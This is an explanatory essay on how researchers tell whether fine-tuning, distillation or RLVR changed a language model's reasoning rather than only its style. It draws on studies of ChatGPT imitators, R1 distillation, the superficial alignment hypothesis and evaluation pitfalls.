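# What evidence would establish that training changed a model's reasoning rather than its style

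## Style, reasoning and the ways a score can rise

A language model is a program that continues text, and a chatbot is a language model that has gone through several stages of training. A late stage often raises the model's scores on mathematics or logic tests, and often makes its answers sound more careful. Researchers disagree about what causes these changes. The training may have given the model a new way to work out answers. Or it may have made the model use an old ability more often, supplied it with the test answers, or changed only how it writes. Anyone who relies on the score needs to know which, because memorised answers, unlike a new method, don't carry over to new problems.

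### How a model learns

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses its weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The weights are adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that start out random. In pretraining, a program runs the model over a very large body of text and, at each position, adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Pretraining does not label continuations as good or bad answers. Most of the base models in the cases below, meaning the models before the training in question, had gone through little more than pretraining.

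A program generates text by picking a token according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. The pick usually involves chance, so a hundred attempts at the same question can produce many different answers.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same procedure as pretraining, but the text consists of example answers for the model to reproduce. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter on top. Nobody can therefore remove the new style and look at what remains.

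Distillation is supervised fine-tuning of one model, the student, on examples that another model, the teacher, wrote. *Beyond Compression* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example that asks for every real x satisfying x⁴ − 8x² + 15 = 0. The solution substitutes y = x², factors y² − 8y + 15 into (y − 3)(y − 5), finds that x² is 3 or 5, and gives the roots ±√3 and ±√5. The steps before the final answer are a reasoning trace. Real traces in the paper's data average about 3,000 tokens. This training is off-policy because the student learns from text it did not write. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token in them.

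Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems with known answers and does not need worked solutions. The model attempts each problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes accepted attempts more likely and rejected ones less likely. Because the program checks only the final answer, training also reinforces whatever else the accepted attempts have in common, such as a layout or a lucky shortcut.

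Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, describe the effect with a formula, for the case in which a penalty keeps the trained model close to the base model. Let p₀(y) be the base model's probability of writing the response y, R(y) the reward for it, and β the strength of the penalty. The optimum of the training is then

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

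where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Take a reward of 1 for a correct response, 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.2. Every correct response gains a factor of e⁵, about 148, over every wrong one. A problem that the base model solved once in a hundred attempts becomes one that the trained model solves about 60 times in a hundred. A problem with a success probability of exactly zero stays at zero. Real training runs need not reach this optimum, and the formula treats each problem on its own, whereas practice on one problem also changes what a model does on others. Still, it shows how a huge jump in a score can come from behaviour that was there before.

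### Where style ends and reasoning begins

Reasoning here means the computation that leads from a question to an answer, whatever text accompanies it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as a search through intermediate steps whose number depends on the problem. The broader definition is more useful here because it doesn't assume what kind of computation the training changed. Style means whatever could change in the text while that computation stayed the same, such as tone, layout, length and stock phrases. If a model solves a quartic equation by setting y = x², the substitution is normally part of its reasoning, while putting the four roots in a bulleted list is style.

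Researchers disagree about whether current models reason at all. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that the standard definitions of reasoning do not fit what these networks compute, while *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that simulated reasoning counts as reasoning. The cases below do not depend on who is right, because they concern what a given piece of training changed. A sceptic can replace "reasoning" with "answer-producing computation" throughout without changing any result.

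Style and reasoning are hard to separate because models do at least some of their reasoning in the text they write. A network has a fixed number of layers and runs through them once for each new token, which limits how many dependent steps fit into a single pass. Each written token becomes input to the next pass, so the model can build on intermediate results it has written down. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, prove that on some tasks no model can do better than a fixed ceiling without the content of its trace, however it was trained. When they erased the traces of open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes an older result that supports this. In 2021, researchers fine-tuned a model with six billion weights to answer school maths problems without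 intermediate steps, and its accuracy was 5.2%, compared with 20.6% with them.

Suppose a model wrongly factors the expression above as (y − 2)(y − 6). If it then writes "let me check" and substitutes x² = 2 into the equation, it gets 4 − 16 + 15 = 3 instead of zero, and it can correct itself. The substitution is part of the model's reasoning, while the phrase is a mannerism that any model could pick up from examples. Training that makes "let me check" more common may have changed the model's style, its reasoning or both, and counting the phrase does not show which.

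Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, used a language model to classify the rechecks in reasoning traces and found that roughly 85–95% only confirmed what the trace already had, while the rest caught an error. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared small open models with and without training for long reasoning. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21–55% of the traces from the reasoning-trained models and 3–15% of the others, and expressions of doubt appeared in 25–85% and 4–28%. The two habits look equally thoughtful on the page, but only self-correction was associated with accuracy. When a reasoning-trained model attempted the same question several times, the attempts with a self-correction were right more often, by about 27 percentage points, while the attempts with expressed doubt were right no more often than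 the rest. This is a correlation, and an attempt may contain a correction because it was already going well. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) finds that even some written calculations have no causal effect on the final answer.

### Four explanations and a fault in the marking

Suppose a model scores 50% on a maths test of 100 questions, then 75% after fine-tuning. Both times, the test counts the answer the model gives most often to each question, to reduce the effect of chance. Where did the 25 extra marks come from?

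A score may also rise because the marking program missed correct answers from the base model. Suppose the base model answered 25 questions correctly in plain text, as in "The answer is 12", but the program looked only for a number inside a typeset box. Fine-tuning that taught the model to use the box would raise the score without making any of those answers more correct. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) tested for this on 500 science questions, using the outputs of a base model and its RLVR-trained successor. A marking program that read only boxed answers reported a gain of 30.6 points, while one that also read answers stated in the text found a gain of 9.8 points in the same outputs. Across four such pairs of models with about seven billion weights each, this fault accounted for 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The figure was about 2% for a pair with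 32 billion weights and a different training recipe, so the fault has to be checked for in each case. Marking programs can also misread a base model that discusses a wrong answer before correcting it. *Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that continued a question with a wrong option and then explained, as a textbook might, why that option was wrong. A program that read only the first letter would mark this response as an error.

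A change of style or format can raise a score even when the marking program reads everything correctly. The base model may have worked through 25 problems to the end but started a new exercise each time without stating a result, because its training rewarded continuing a page of exercises. After fine-tuning, it states the result and stops. In one of Lyu's pilot runs, a base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its outputs. If a person or another model marks the written working, neater and more confident working can also raise the average mark from 50 to 75, even if it contains all the same mistakes.

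Elicitation means that the model already had an ability and training made it use that ability more often or more reliably. Suppose that on 25 questions the base model gave the right answer in 30% of its attempts and one particular wrong answer in 60%, and that training swapped the two figures. The score rises to 75%. Yet if the base model had tried any one of those questions twenty times, the chance of at least one correct answer would have been above 99.9%. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost everything in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly selects how it answers. On this view, most gains from fine-tuning are either elicitation or style.

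With recall, the 25 questions or close copies of them were in the training data, which researchers call contamination, and the model now gives the memorised answers. It would score 50% again on 100 new questions of the same difficulty. The line between recall and reasoning can be unclear, however. Nwadike and colleagues ask the reader to imagine one model that has seen three school maths problems of a certain type and another that has seen 10,000. Neither has seen the next problem of that type, but the first model may have to reason through it while the second may only need to apply a familiar pattern.

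New inference is a procedure, absent in usable form from the base model, for reaching answers. Perhaps the 25 questions all require the model to turn a story into an equation and then solve it by substitution. The base model could do each step when asked for it separately but never combined them in thousands of attempts, whereas the trained model does. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) calls this situation composition-limited and shows in experiments with three small models that RLVR does not automatically resolve it. Models that reliably performed every step still failed to improve when their attempts never included a complete solution, because there was nothing to reward. After a modest amount of supervised training on combined problems, they solved a few, and RLVR then produced large gains.

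The score ends at 75% under all five accounts, so researchers cannot use it to tell them apart. They have to vary the problems, the number of attempts they allow the base model, or the content of the training data. To remove that content, they can, for example, train on worked solutions with wrong numbers or run RLVR with a reward that ignores whether the answer is right.

| Explanation | On unfamiliar problems | In many samples from the base model | With the content removed from the training data |
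|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the marking | Gain on any subject the same program marks; none with a better program | Even its ordinary answers are already right | Gain survives if the new answer format does |
| Style or format | Gain wherever the same form earns marks, whatever the subject | Some samples already have the form that earns the marks | Gain survives if the form does |
| Elicitation | Gain on kinds of problem the base model sometimes solved | Correct answers to nearly all the newly solved problems | Much of the gain can survive, since the data only has to trigger the ability |
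| Recall | No gain | Correct answers are rare if the leak came in fine-tuning, common if it came in pretraining | Gain disappears if the removed content included the answers |
| New inference | Gain on new problems that need the procedure | Few or no correct answers, even in a large number of samples | Little or no gain |

The table's predictions are for pure cases. *How2Everything* (2026) tested the predictions in the style row using instructions for everyday tasks. If its gains came from format, the same fine-tuning should have worked about as well on versions of the model from early in pretraining, and training on a few topics should have helped on all the others. Such tests are easy to interpret when the result is clear, but several entries in the table are not entirely clear.

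Recall is hard to tell from elicitation if the leak happened in pretraining, because the base model's samples will already contain the right answers. As a further check, Qu suggests testing the component skills separately. A model that solves whole problems but fails at their parts may have memorised the problems, although it may also have found a route the researchers did not think of. Li, Zhu and colleagues instead rearrange the digits in a problem so that the method stays the same but the correct answer changes.

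If a gain survives when correct content is removed from the training data, training may still have changed more than the model's style. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) reports that a little fine-tuning on incorrect solutions enabled significant gains in later reinforcement learning, as long as the solutions showed habits such as checking and backing out of dead ends. The model could use those habits in its reasoning even though the solutions were wrong.

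Whether a gain counts as elicitation or new inference depends on how many attempts the base model gets, so neither label means much without that number. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem that takes five steps. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.3, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the model solves the problem with probability 0.168. They count this as a new capability, because the problem has gone from practically unsolvable to solvable. But 128 attempts at the lower rate would still include a success about a quarter of the time, and a thousand attempts would include one about nine times in ten. A researcher who stopped at 128 would therefore probably report new inference, while one who went on to a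 thousand would probably report elicitation.

The 25-mark gain may also have more than one source. It is a net figure, which could result from 35 gains and 10 losses. *Reachability Is Not Realization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual questions through four comparisons of RLVR-trained models with their base models, using 300 questions in each. Per comparison, the trained model answered between 11 and 68 questions that the base model had not, and lost between 6 and 24 that the base model had answered. Ten of the invented model's gains could come from the box, fifteen from elicitation and the rest from a leak, and each group would need its own test.

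## Models trained to imitate ChatGPT in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and kept its weights private, but anyone could collect its answers. Within months, several groups had fine-tuned open models on those answers. The makers of one, Vicuna, rated it at 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and some people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*. Most of them had just built their own imitation model, Koala, and the quality of the new imitations surprised them at first.

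"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes fine-tuning three base models on ChatGPT output: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, and Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion and with 13 billion. The training data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. The paper varies the amount of data and the base model separately to compare their effects.

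For the human evaluation, 71 crowdworkers judged answers to 255 prompts. Workers compared unlabelled answers from ChatGPT and an imitator, and picked the better one or called them equal. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The team also ran four standard tests: Natural Questions (factual questions people type into a search engine), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), HumanEval (writing short programs) and GSM8K (school maths word problems).

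The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The tests gave a very different result. None of the four showed an improvement over the base model, and some showed a decline. On Natural Questions the larger LLaMA scored 20% before the imitation training and 15% after it, against 31% for ChatGPT. More imitation data didn't help: the crowd's verdicts soon levelled off, and accuracy stayed flat or fell. A better base model raised both. (GPT-2 and LLaMA differ in more than size, so "better" is safer here than "larger".)

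Some of the fall in Natural Questions scores may come from the marking. The test accepts only an exact match with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to chat may be marked wrong for giving the right answer in a full sentence. MMLU avoids this problem because the team checked which answer letter the model gave the highest probability, and imitation did not improve scores there either.

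Narrow imitation worked much better. Training the larger LLaMA on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions raised its score on that benchmark from 20% to 27%. Copying ChatGPT could therefore raise a score on a task that the copied text covered closely, but copying its general conversation did not raise scores across other tasks.

### Why the raters missed the gap

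The imitation models learned to copy nearly everything a rater could see in ChatGPT's answers. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base LLaMA did the same 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% rate for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of outputs with an authoritative tone rose even faster, from 57% to 99% after the first 20 million tokens.

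One of the prompts asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. Like ChatGPT, the imitator gave an overview, a numbered list of differences and a summary. But it wrongly stated that standard REINFORCE, which has no critic, uses a separate critic for each action. A crowdworker would have to know the subject or look it up to notice the error. The team had also removed prompts about programming because it judged that crowdworkers could not review them reliably. That was sensible, but it excluded questions on which a wrong answer can visibly fail. The team also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings showed the same trends as the crowdworkers', with a somewhat stronger preference for ChatGPT.

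*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) isolated the effect of confidence by instructing models to answer more or less assertively and comparing crowdworkers' error reports with those of experts. Crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors overall and were less likely to spot errors in assertive answers. The problem persists with newer models. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of a statement before and after reading a model's response to it. Most of the ways models objected to a false statement did not reliably lower its rating.

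The raters in 2023 were right about some things. The imitation models stayed on task, while the base models often ignored the instruction, and this is a real improvement for users. Human preference is good evidence of qualities a reader can judge from the text, but not of anything the reader would have to look up or work out. Some public leaderboards based on human votes now adjust their ratings for style.

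The study is also weaker evidence about reasoning than people often take it to be. GSM8K was the only one of the four tests on which the models wrote out their working, and most of the argument rests on factual knowledge. A better procedure might well help a model solve a maths problem when it can already do each step, but it won't help the model name the singer of a particular song if that fact was missing from its pretraining.

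### Copying the working as well as the answer

The ChatGPT conversations used to train imitation models in 2023 consisted mostly of finished answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes long reasoning traces, along with smaller models distilled from it on about 800,000 examples. One of the smaller models started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this distilled model scored higher on every benchmark than the same base model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists scores of 72.6% for the distilled model and 47.0% for the one trained with reinforcement learning.

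Far fewer examples could be enough. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Hu, Lu and colleagues trained the same base model on R1's answers to 920 older AIME problems. They kept every answer, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. These errors may matter less than they seem to, since *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* found no reliable link between correct traces and correct final answers. Hu, Lu and colleagues then compared their student with three public models that other groups had trained from the same base with RLVR. The table gives average accuracy over repeated attempts, in per cent. HMMT is another school mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and MATH500 is an easier mathematics set.

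| Test | Base model | SimpleRL (RLVR) | ORZ (RLVR) | DAPO (RLVR) | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.1 | 28.6 | 44.4 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 34.5 | 34.8 | 49.2 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 19.8 | 13.4 | 34.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 41.1 | 47.3 | 55.3 | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| MATH500 | 75.2 | 82.4 | 90.8 | 67.2 | 94.1 |

Format explains some of these differences. DAPO scored below its base model on MATH500, apparently because every answer in its training data was a whole number. On one problem it worked out 3/56 and then answered with an integer. The base model was just as sensitive to format, and a different prompt template cut its MATH500 score from 70.1% to 41.7%. But all AIME answers are whole numbers, so DAPO's tendency to give whole numbers can't explain why it trailed the distilled model there. The gain also isn't confined to school competitions, since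 the student improved on science questions after training only on mathematics.

Distillation does not always beat RLVR. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the same DAPO model with a different distilled student of Qwen2.5-32B, and the DAPO model did better. The ranking seems to depend on the training questions, the teacher's traces and the tests.

The base model still matters as much as it did in 2023. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights scored 7% on AIME after fine-tuning on about 1,000 curated traces, while the version with 32 billion scored 37%. Gudibande and colleagues held a view close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, and the later successes fit it quite well. Qwen2.5-32B was a far stronger starting point than LLaMA, so the change from training on answers to training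 on traces can't explain all of the improvement.

### Whether "wait" is a mannerism

Hu and colleagues counted ten expressions that they call anthropomorphic, such as "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "hold on", and nine logical connectors, such as "but", "however" and "alternatively". Their distilled model used both groups much more often than the base model or the RLVR models. The RLVR models' responses tended to list numbered steps and follow them to the end, while the distilled model's responses repeatedly changed approach and expressed self-doubt.

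If those words are only style, a model should do equally well without them. The team blocked the student from generating 16 such expressions, using slightly more random sampling than in the table. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 50.3% on AIME 2024 and from 52.9% to 38.0% on AIME 2025, but only from 93.8% to 91.7% on the easier MATH500. The student still performed about as well as the RLVR models. In one trace, it got around the block by switching to Chinese, where it wrote the equivalent of "but wait a moment" and went back over the problem. This suggests it had learned more than a list of English words.

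The team also asked GPT-4o to count changes of approach and moments of self-monitoring. On AIME 2024, the student averaged about eight of each per response. With the words blocked, it averaged between four and five, still more than the RLVR models. These counts are weaker evidence than they look because the instructions gave phrases such as "wait, maybe my approach is wrong here" as examples, so GPT-4o may have missed reconsiderations that lacked such phrases.

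Blocking "but" and "another" may also do harm simply by forcing a model into awkward sentences. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) controls for this. Blocking words at points where the model's internal state carried the most information about the right answer clearly reduced maths accuracy, while blocking other words had little or no effect.

Two other experiments had the opposite result. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, blocked a similar list of words in three reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. On three sets of competition problems, accuracy fell by less than three points at worst and rose by six at best, while the traces became 13–31% shorter. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports minimal losses from a similar block in a small model distilled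 from R1. The second result rules out the explanation that distilled models need the words and RLVR models don't.

More likely, the words and the procedure are only loosely connected. Most rechecks only confirm what a trace already contains, so a model can often lose them without doing worse. Blocking a word also may not stop the recheck. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model without its usual words still noticed that one root of an equation was invalid and discarded it.

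*Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) examined when "wait" appears in a reasoning trace. The researchers cut traces off at successive points, made the model answer immediately and recorded the probability of the correct answer. In successful traces, this probability usually jumped at one point instead of rising steadily. A "wait" before the jump tended to begin a new approach, while one after it tended to recheck a settled answer. The study compared two students of R1 built on Qwen2.5-32B, one trained on about 1,000 examples and the other on about 800,000. The student trained on fewer examples had picked up much of the pattern, but its use of such words coincided less closely with the jumps. This is only a correlation, though it suggests that a student can learn to write "wait" before it learns when reconsidering is useful. The same may be true of length. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry)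 or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that R1's students matched the length of its traces but not the way R1's effort varied with difficulty.

### Learning from a teacher that fails

A student might also improve by learning the teacher's answers. Li, Kong and colleagues (August 2026) tested this in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* using on-policy distillation, which trains the student on its own attempts. They had each teacher try every training problem four times, then formed three sets of 25,000 problems: those the teacher solved every time, those it never solved, and a random selection. The students ended up almost equally accurate whichever set they trained on. If they had been learning the teacher's answers, they should have gained much less from the problems it never solved. Even grade-school problems produced more than 80% of the usual gain.

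Training on English maths problems also improved the students' results on Chinese maths problems, on programming, and on chains of problems in which one answer feeds into the next. Weaknesses carried over from teacher to student too. One student started with a higher science score than its teacher, and training lowered that score even when all the training problems were mathematical. Memorising solutions to maths problems would not cause this drop in science.

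Li and colleagues conclude that the teacher passes on its reasoning behaviour. Their experiment provides much stronger evidence against recall than for any particular alternative. They did not identify which habits moved from teacher to student, and the students already had many reasoning habits from earlier distillation from R1. The broad transfer also appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. A teacher with 14 billion weights and a different origin produced a much weaker student than a related teacher with 7 billion, although the larger teacher was clearly more accurate. Because a related teacher is in effect the student's own base model with different further training, the student may be learning to use abilities that were already in its weights. The gain would then be elicitation, however broadly it transfers.

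## How much information fine-tuning adds to a model

If a teacher mostly helps a related student use abilities it already has, fine-tuning should need to add very little to a model. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) generalized this into the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that later training mainly teaches a model which familiar format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough.

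The team fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all. Most were good answers from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Crowdworkers then compared the new model with other chatbots on 300 prompts. They rated its answer as equal to GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, and they tended to prefer it to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. (Later experiments, covered in the next section, cut the number of examples to ten.)

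This result fits the hypothesis, but a thousand examples might also teach a model something new. The crowdworkers judged by preference, a method that had missed many errors in models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Format and ability were also hard to separate. Zhou and colleagues noticed in early experiments that a uniform answer format generally improved performance, and they suspected that it helped the model form a chain of thought.

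Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and fine-tuned models token by token. They had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 prompts. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly greetings, connectives and refusals, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". The two models also differed less later in an answer.

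In this comparison, however, the base model only continues text that the chat model has written. If a fine-tuned model solves the quartic equation from the first section by writing "Let y = x²", the base model may well predict every later token once it is given those words. The count would then include only one or two shifted tokens in a long solution, even though those tokens determined the method. A word such as "However" can also begin a new approach, as "wait" sometimes does. In chat answers it more often introduces a caution, so the finding is much better evidence about conversation than about mathematics.

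Lin and colleagues also obtained good chat answers without fine-tuning. They put an instruction and three sample answers before each question, and some strong base models then did as well as or better than their fine-tuned versions.

### Errors of format and errors of reasoning

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx tested the claim on two tasks with right answers: GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and two-step questions, such as which government post was held by the actress who played a certain film role. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set (7,500 examples for maths and 2,700 for the two-step questions).

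They then collected every wrong answer from the base and fine-tuned models and had GPT-4o check each one separately for different kinds of error, so one answer could have several. A maths answer had a formatting error if it did not consist of an explanation, four hash signs and a final result. It had a reasoning error if it misread the problem or took a wrong step, and a calculation error if the arithmetic was wrong.

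Formatting errors largely stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning and calculation errors kept falling up to the full training set. For the smaller model, the number of reasoning errors correlated with the total number of wrong answers with an r² of 0.98 in maths and 0.99 on the two-step questions, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. For formatting errors, r² was 0.93 in maths and 0.83 on the two-step questions.

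These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They seem to rest on only four versions of one model, and almost any wrong answer to a maths problem contains some mistake in reasoning. GPT-4o may also have found such mistakes too readily, since the prompt for reasoning errors described the response as incorrect, while the prompt for formatting errors did not. If GPT-4o found a reasoning error in nearly every wrong answer, the falling count of these errors only reflects the rising accuracy.

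The accuracy figures are informative by themselves, though. Raghavendra and colleagues fitted them with the curve P = a · D^(1/b), where P is accuracy in per cent and D is the number of examples. For the smaller Llama 3 model on maths, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, which gives about 36% accuracy after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500. Accuracy therefore rose by roughly 26 points between 100 and 7,500 examples, after the formatting errors had levelled off. The trend was similar on GSM1k, a private set of comparable problems, so leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the gain.

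The content of the examples also matters more than their number. The same model scored 14.7% on GSM8K after training on the 1,000 chat examples from Zhou and colleagues, and 46.5% after training on 1,000 maths examples. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, it preferred the chat-trained model's in 84.4% of cases and the maths-trained model's in 0.24%.

Another experiment separated missing knowledge from poor use of it. The researchers wrote two-step questions about 100 news events that were too recent to be in Llama 3's pretraining data, and put a description of each event in the prompt. The base model answered 34% of the questions correctly, and a version fine-tuned on older two-step questions answered 71% correctly. Some of this gap comes from the base model failing to answer at all, since it also failed on about half of the direct questions, whose answers were in the prompt.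 Fine-tuning the base model on the general chat examples raised its accuracy to 48%. The remaining 23 percentage points seem to come from practice with two-step questions.

These results count against the view that a handful of examples is enough for any task, but they don't show that the models learned a new procedure. A model that already works in steps will make fewer reasoning errors if it just gets each step right more often. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this, saying that the models may have improved their reasoning or learned to apply it effectively. In a later summary, Raghavendra writes that a small amount of fine-tuning gives a model the multistep style, though the reasoning isn't always correct.

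### The shortest program for a task

Part of the disagreement came from words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", which the original hypothesis left undefined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity in bits. A task T consists of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring answers. Its complexity at performance level d is the length of the shortest program P that scores at least d on average:

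C(T_d) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ d }.

The program must contain everything it needs. One that solved 90% of school maths problems would have to cope with English as well as arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. Now let the program also read the weights θ of a trained model. The length of the shortest program that reaches d with this help is C(T_d | θ). The information that the model holds about the task is the difference,

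I(T_d; θ) = C(T_d) − C(T_d | θ).

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that, for many useful tasks, C(T_d) is large but C(T_d | θ) is small when θ is a pretrained model.

No general method can find the shortest program for every task. But any working program gives an upper bound on the shortest one's length. The team therefore wrote three kinds of program and measured their lengths. The first kind stores a prompt, with or without an explanation of the task, and puts it in front of each question. The second stores training examples, fine-tunes the model on them when it runs, and then answers the questions. The third stores an adapter, a small set of extra weights from earlier fine-tuning. The length of each program is the size of its Python script plus whatever it stores, excluding standard software libraries, which count as part of the computer.

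A stored adapter usually takes 16 bits per weight. The programs compress text using the model itself. A token the model gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so one with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Examples that the model could almost have written itself therefore take very few bits. Counting bits puts the earlier arguments about few examples, few weights and clever prompts on one scale. Prompts mostly gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, stored examples at intermediate lengths, and adapters at the longest.

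The models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion. Each was a copy saved at the end of the main pretraining stage. Without adaptation, none scored above 29.6% on GSM8K. BLEU scores the translation task by measuring overlap with a reference translation.

| Task | Model | Without adaptation | With adaptation | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | Olmo3 32B | at most 29.6% | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (0.5 kilobytes) |
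| School maths (GSM8K) | Olmo3 32B | at most 29.6% | 78.4% | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) |
| English to French | Olmo3 7B | 22.6 BLEU | 34.4 BLEU | 3,992 bits (0.5 kilobytes) |

A 151-kilobyte file is about the size of a small photograph, while the pretraining text for Olmo3 7B took up more than 20 terabytes. If the half-kilobyte program for maths was a prompt, as most of the shortest programs were, its script alone took 3,704 bits (463 bytes), which leaves about 80 bytes for the compressed prompt.

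The first gains took relatively few bits, but going from 72.2% to 78.4% took about 275 times as many, and still longer programs brought no substantial improvement. This largely reconciles the hypothesis with the findings of Raghavendra and colleagues, because a task can need few bits to reach one level of performance and many more to reach a higher one.

The word "superficial" has another, conflicting meaning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to whatever a model can gain from changes to the final step, where it selects the next token. The paper found that such changes account for much of alignment but not all of it, and that maths problems need more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that training only the output layer produces programs that are neither short nor accurate. Changes elsewhere in the network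 gave more accurate results with fewer bits, so a small change can still affect computation well before the output.

### Before and after post-training

The team also compared the models at different stages of training. The best program for a randomly initialised Olmo3 7B scored 1.1% on GSM8K, while the best for the pretrained model scored 67.6% and took about 5 million bits. After post-training, which covers all the later fine-tuning, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) had little effect on the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach.

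This reading is reasonable, but the data allow others. The developers of both model families had included training data for GSM8K in post-training, so the finished models had already practised the task. The team acknowledges this and ran two further tasks as a check. More fundamentally, a model would need only a short program after post-training even if post-training had taught it an entirely new procedure, because the measurement shows how little help the finished model needs, whatever the source of its ability. For SmolLM3, the best score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, higher than any the team's programs had obtained from the pretrained version. That increase could reflect either a new ability or easier access to an old one.

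Some of the measured lengths are also far above the true minimum. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best maths score with a program of 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take up about that much, so the program apparently contained a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. But the maths training data is only 3 × 10⁷ bits, according to the paper. A program containing that data and the training code could in principle recreate the fine-tuned model and be less than a thousandth as long.

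### Few bits can still change the reasoning

A short program may contain a procedure. The sentence "If only even powers of x occur, substitute y = x²." has 50 characters, or 400 bits at eight bits each. It is a reminder for a model that often uses this substitution unprompted, but a new method for one that can do each step and has never combined them. Compression would make the rule somewhat shorter for the model that already uses it, but the rule fits easily into half a kilobyte in either case.

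Learning matters of form, on the other hand, can take a lot of information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also used IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding commas. The pretrained Olmo3 7B needed 25 million bits to reach its best score on IFEval, five times as many as for its best score in school maths. Both figures are upper bounds and the training data differed, so the ratio means little. Even an accurate ratio would not show that following such instructions takes deeper reasoning than arithmetic.

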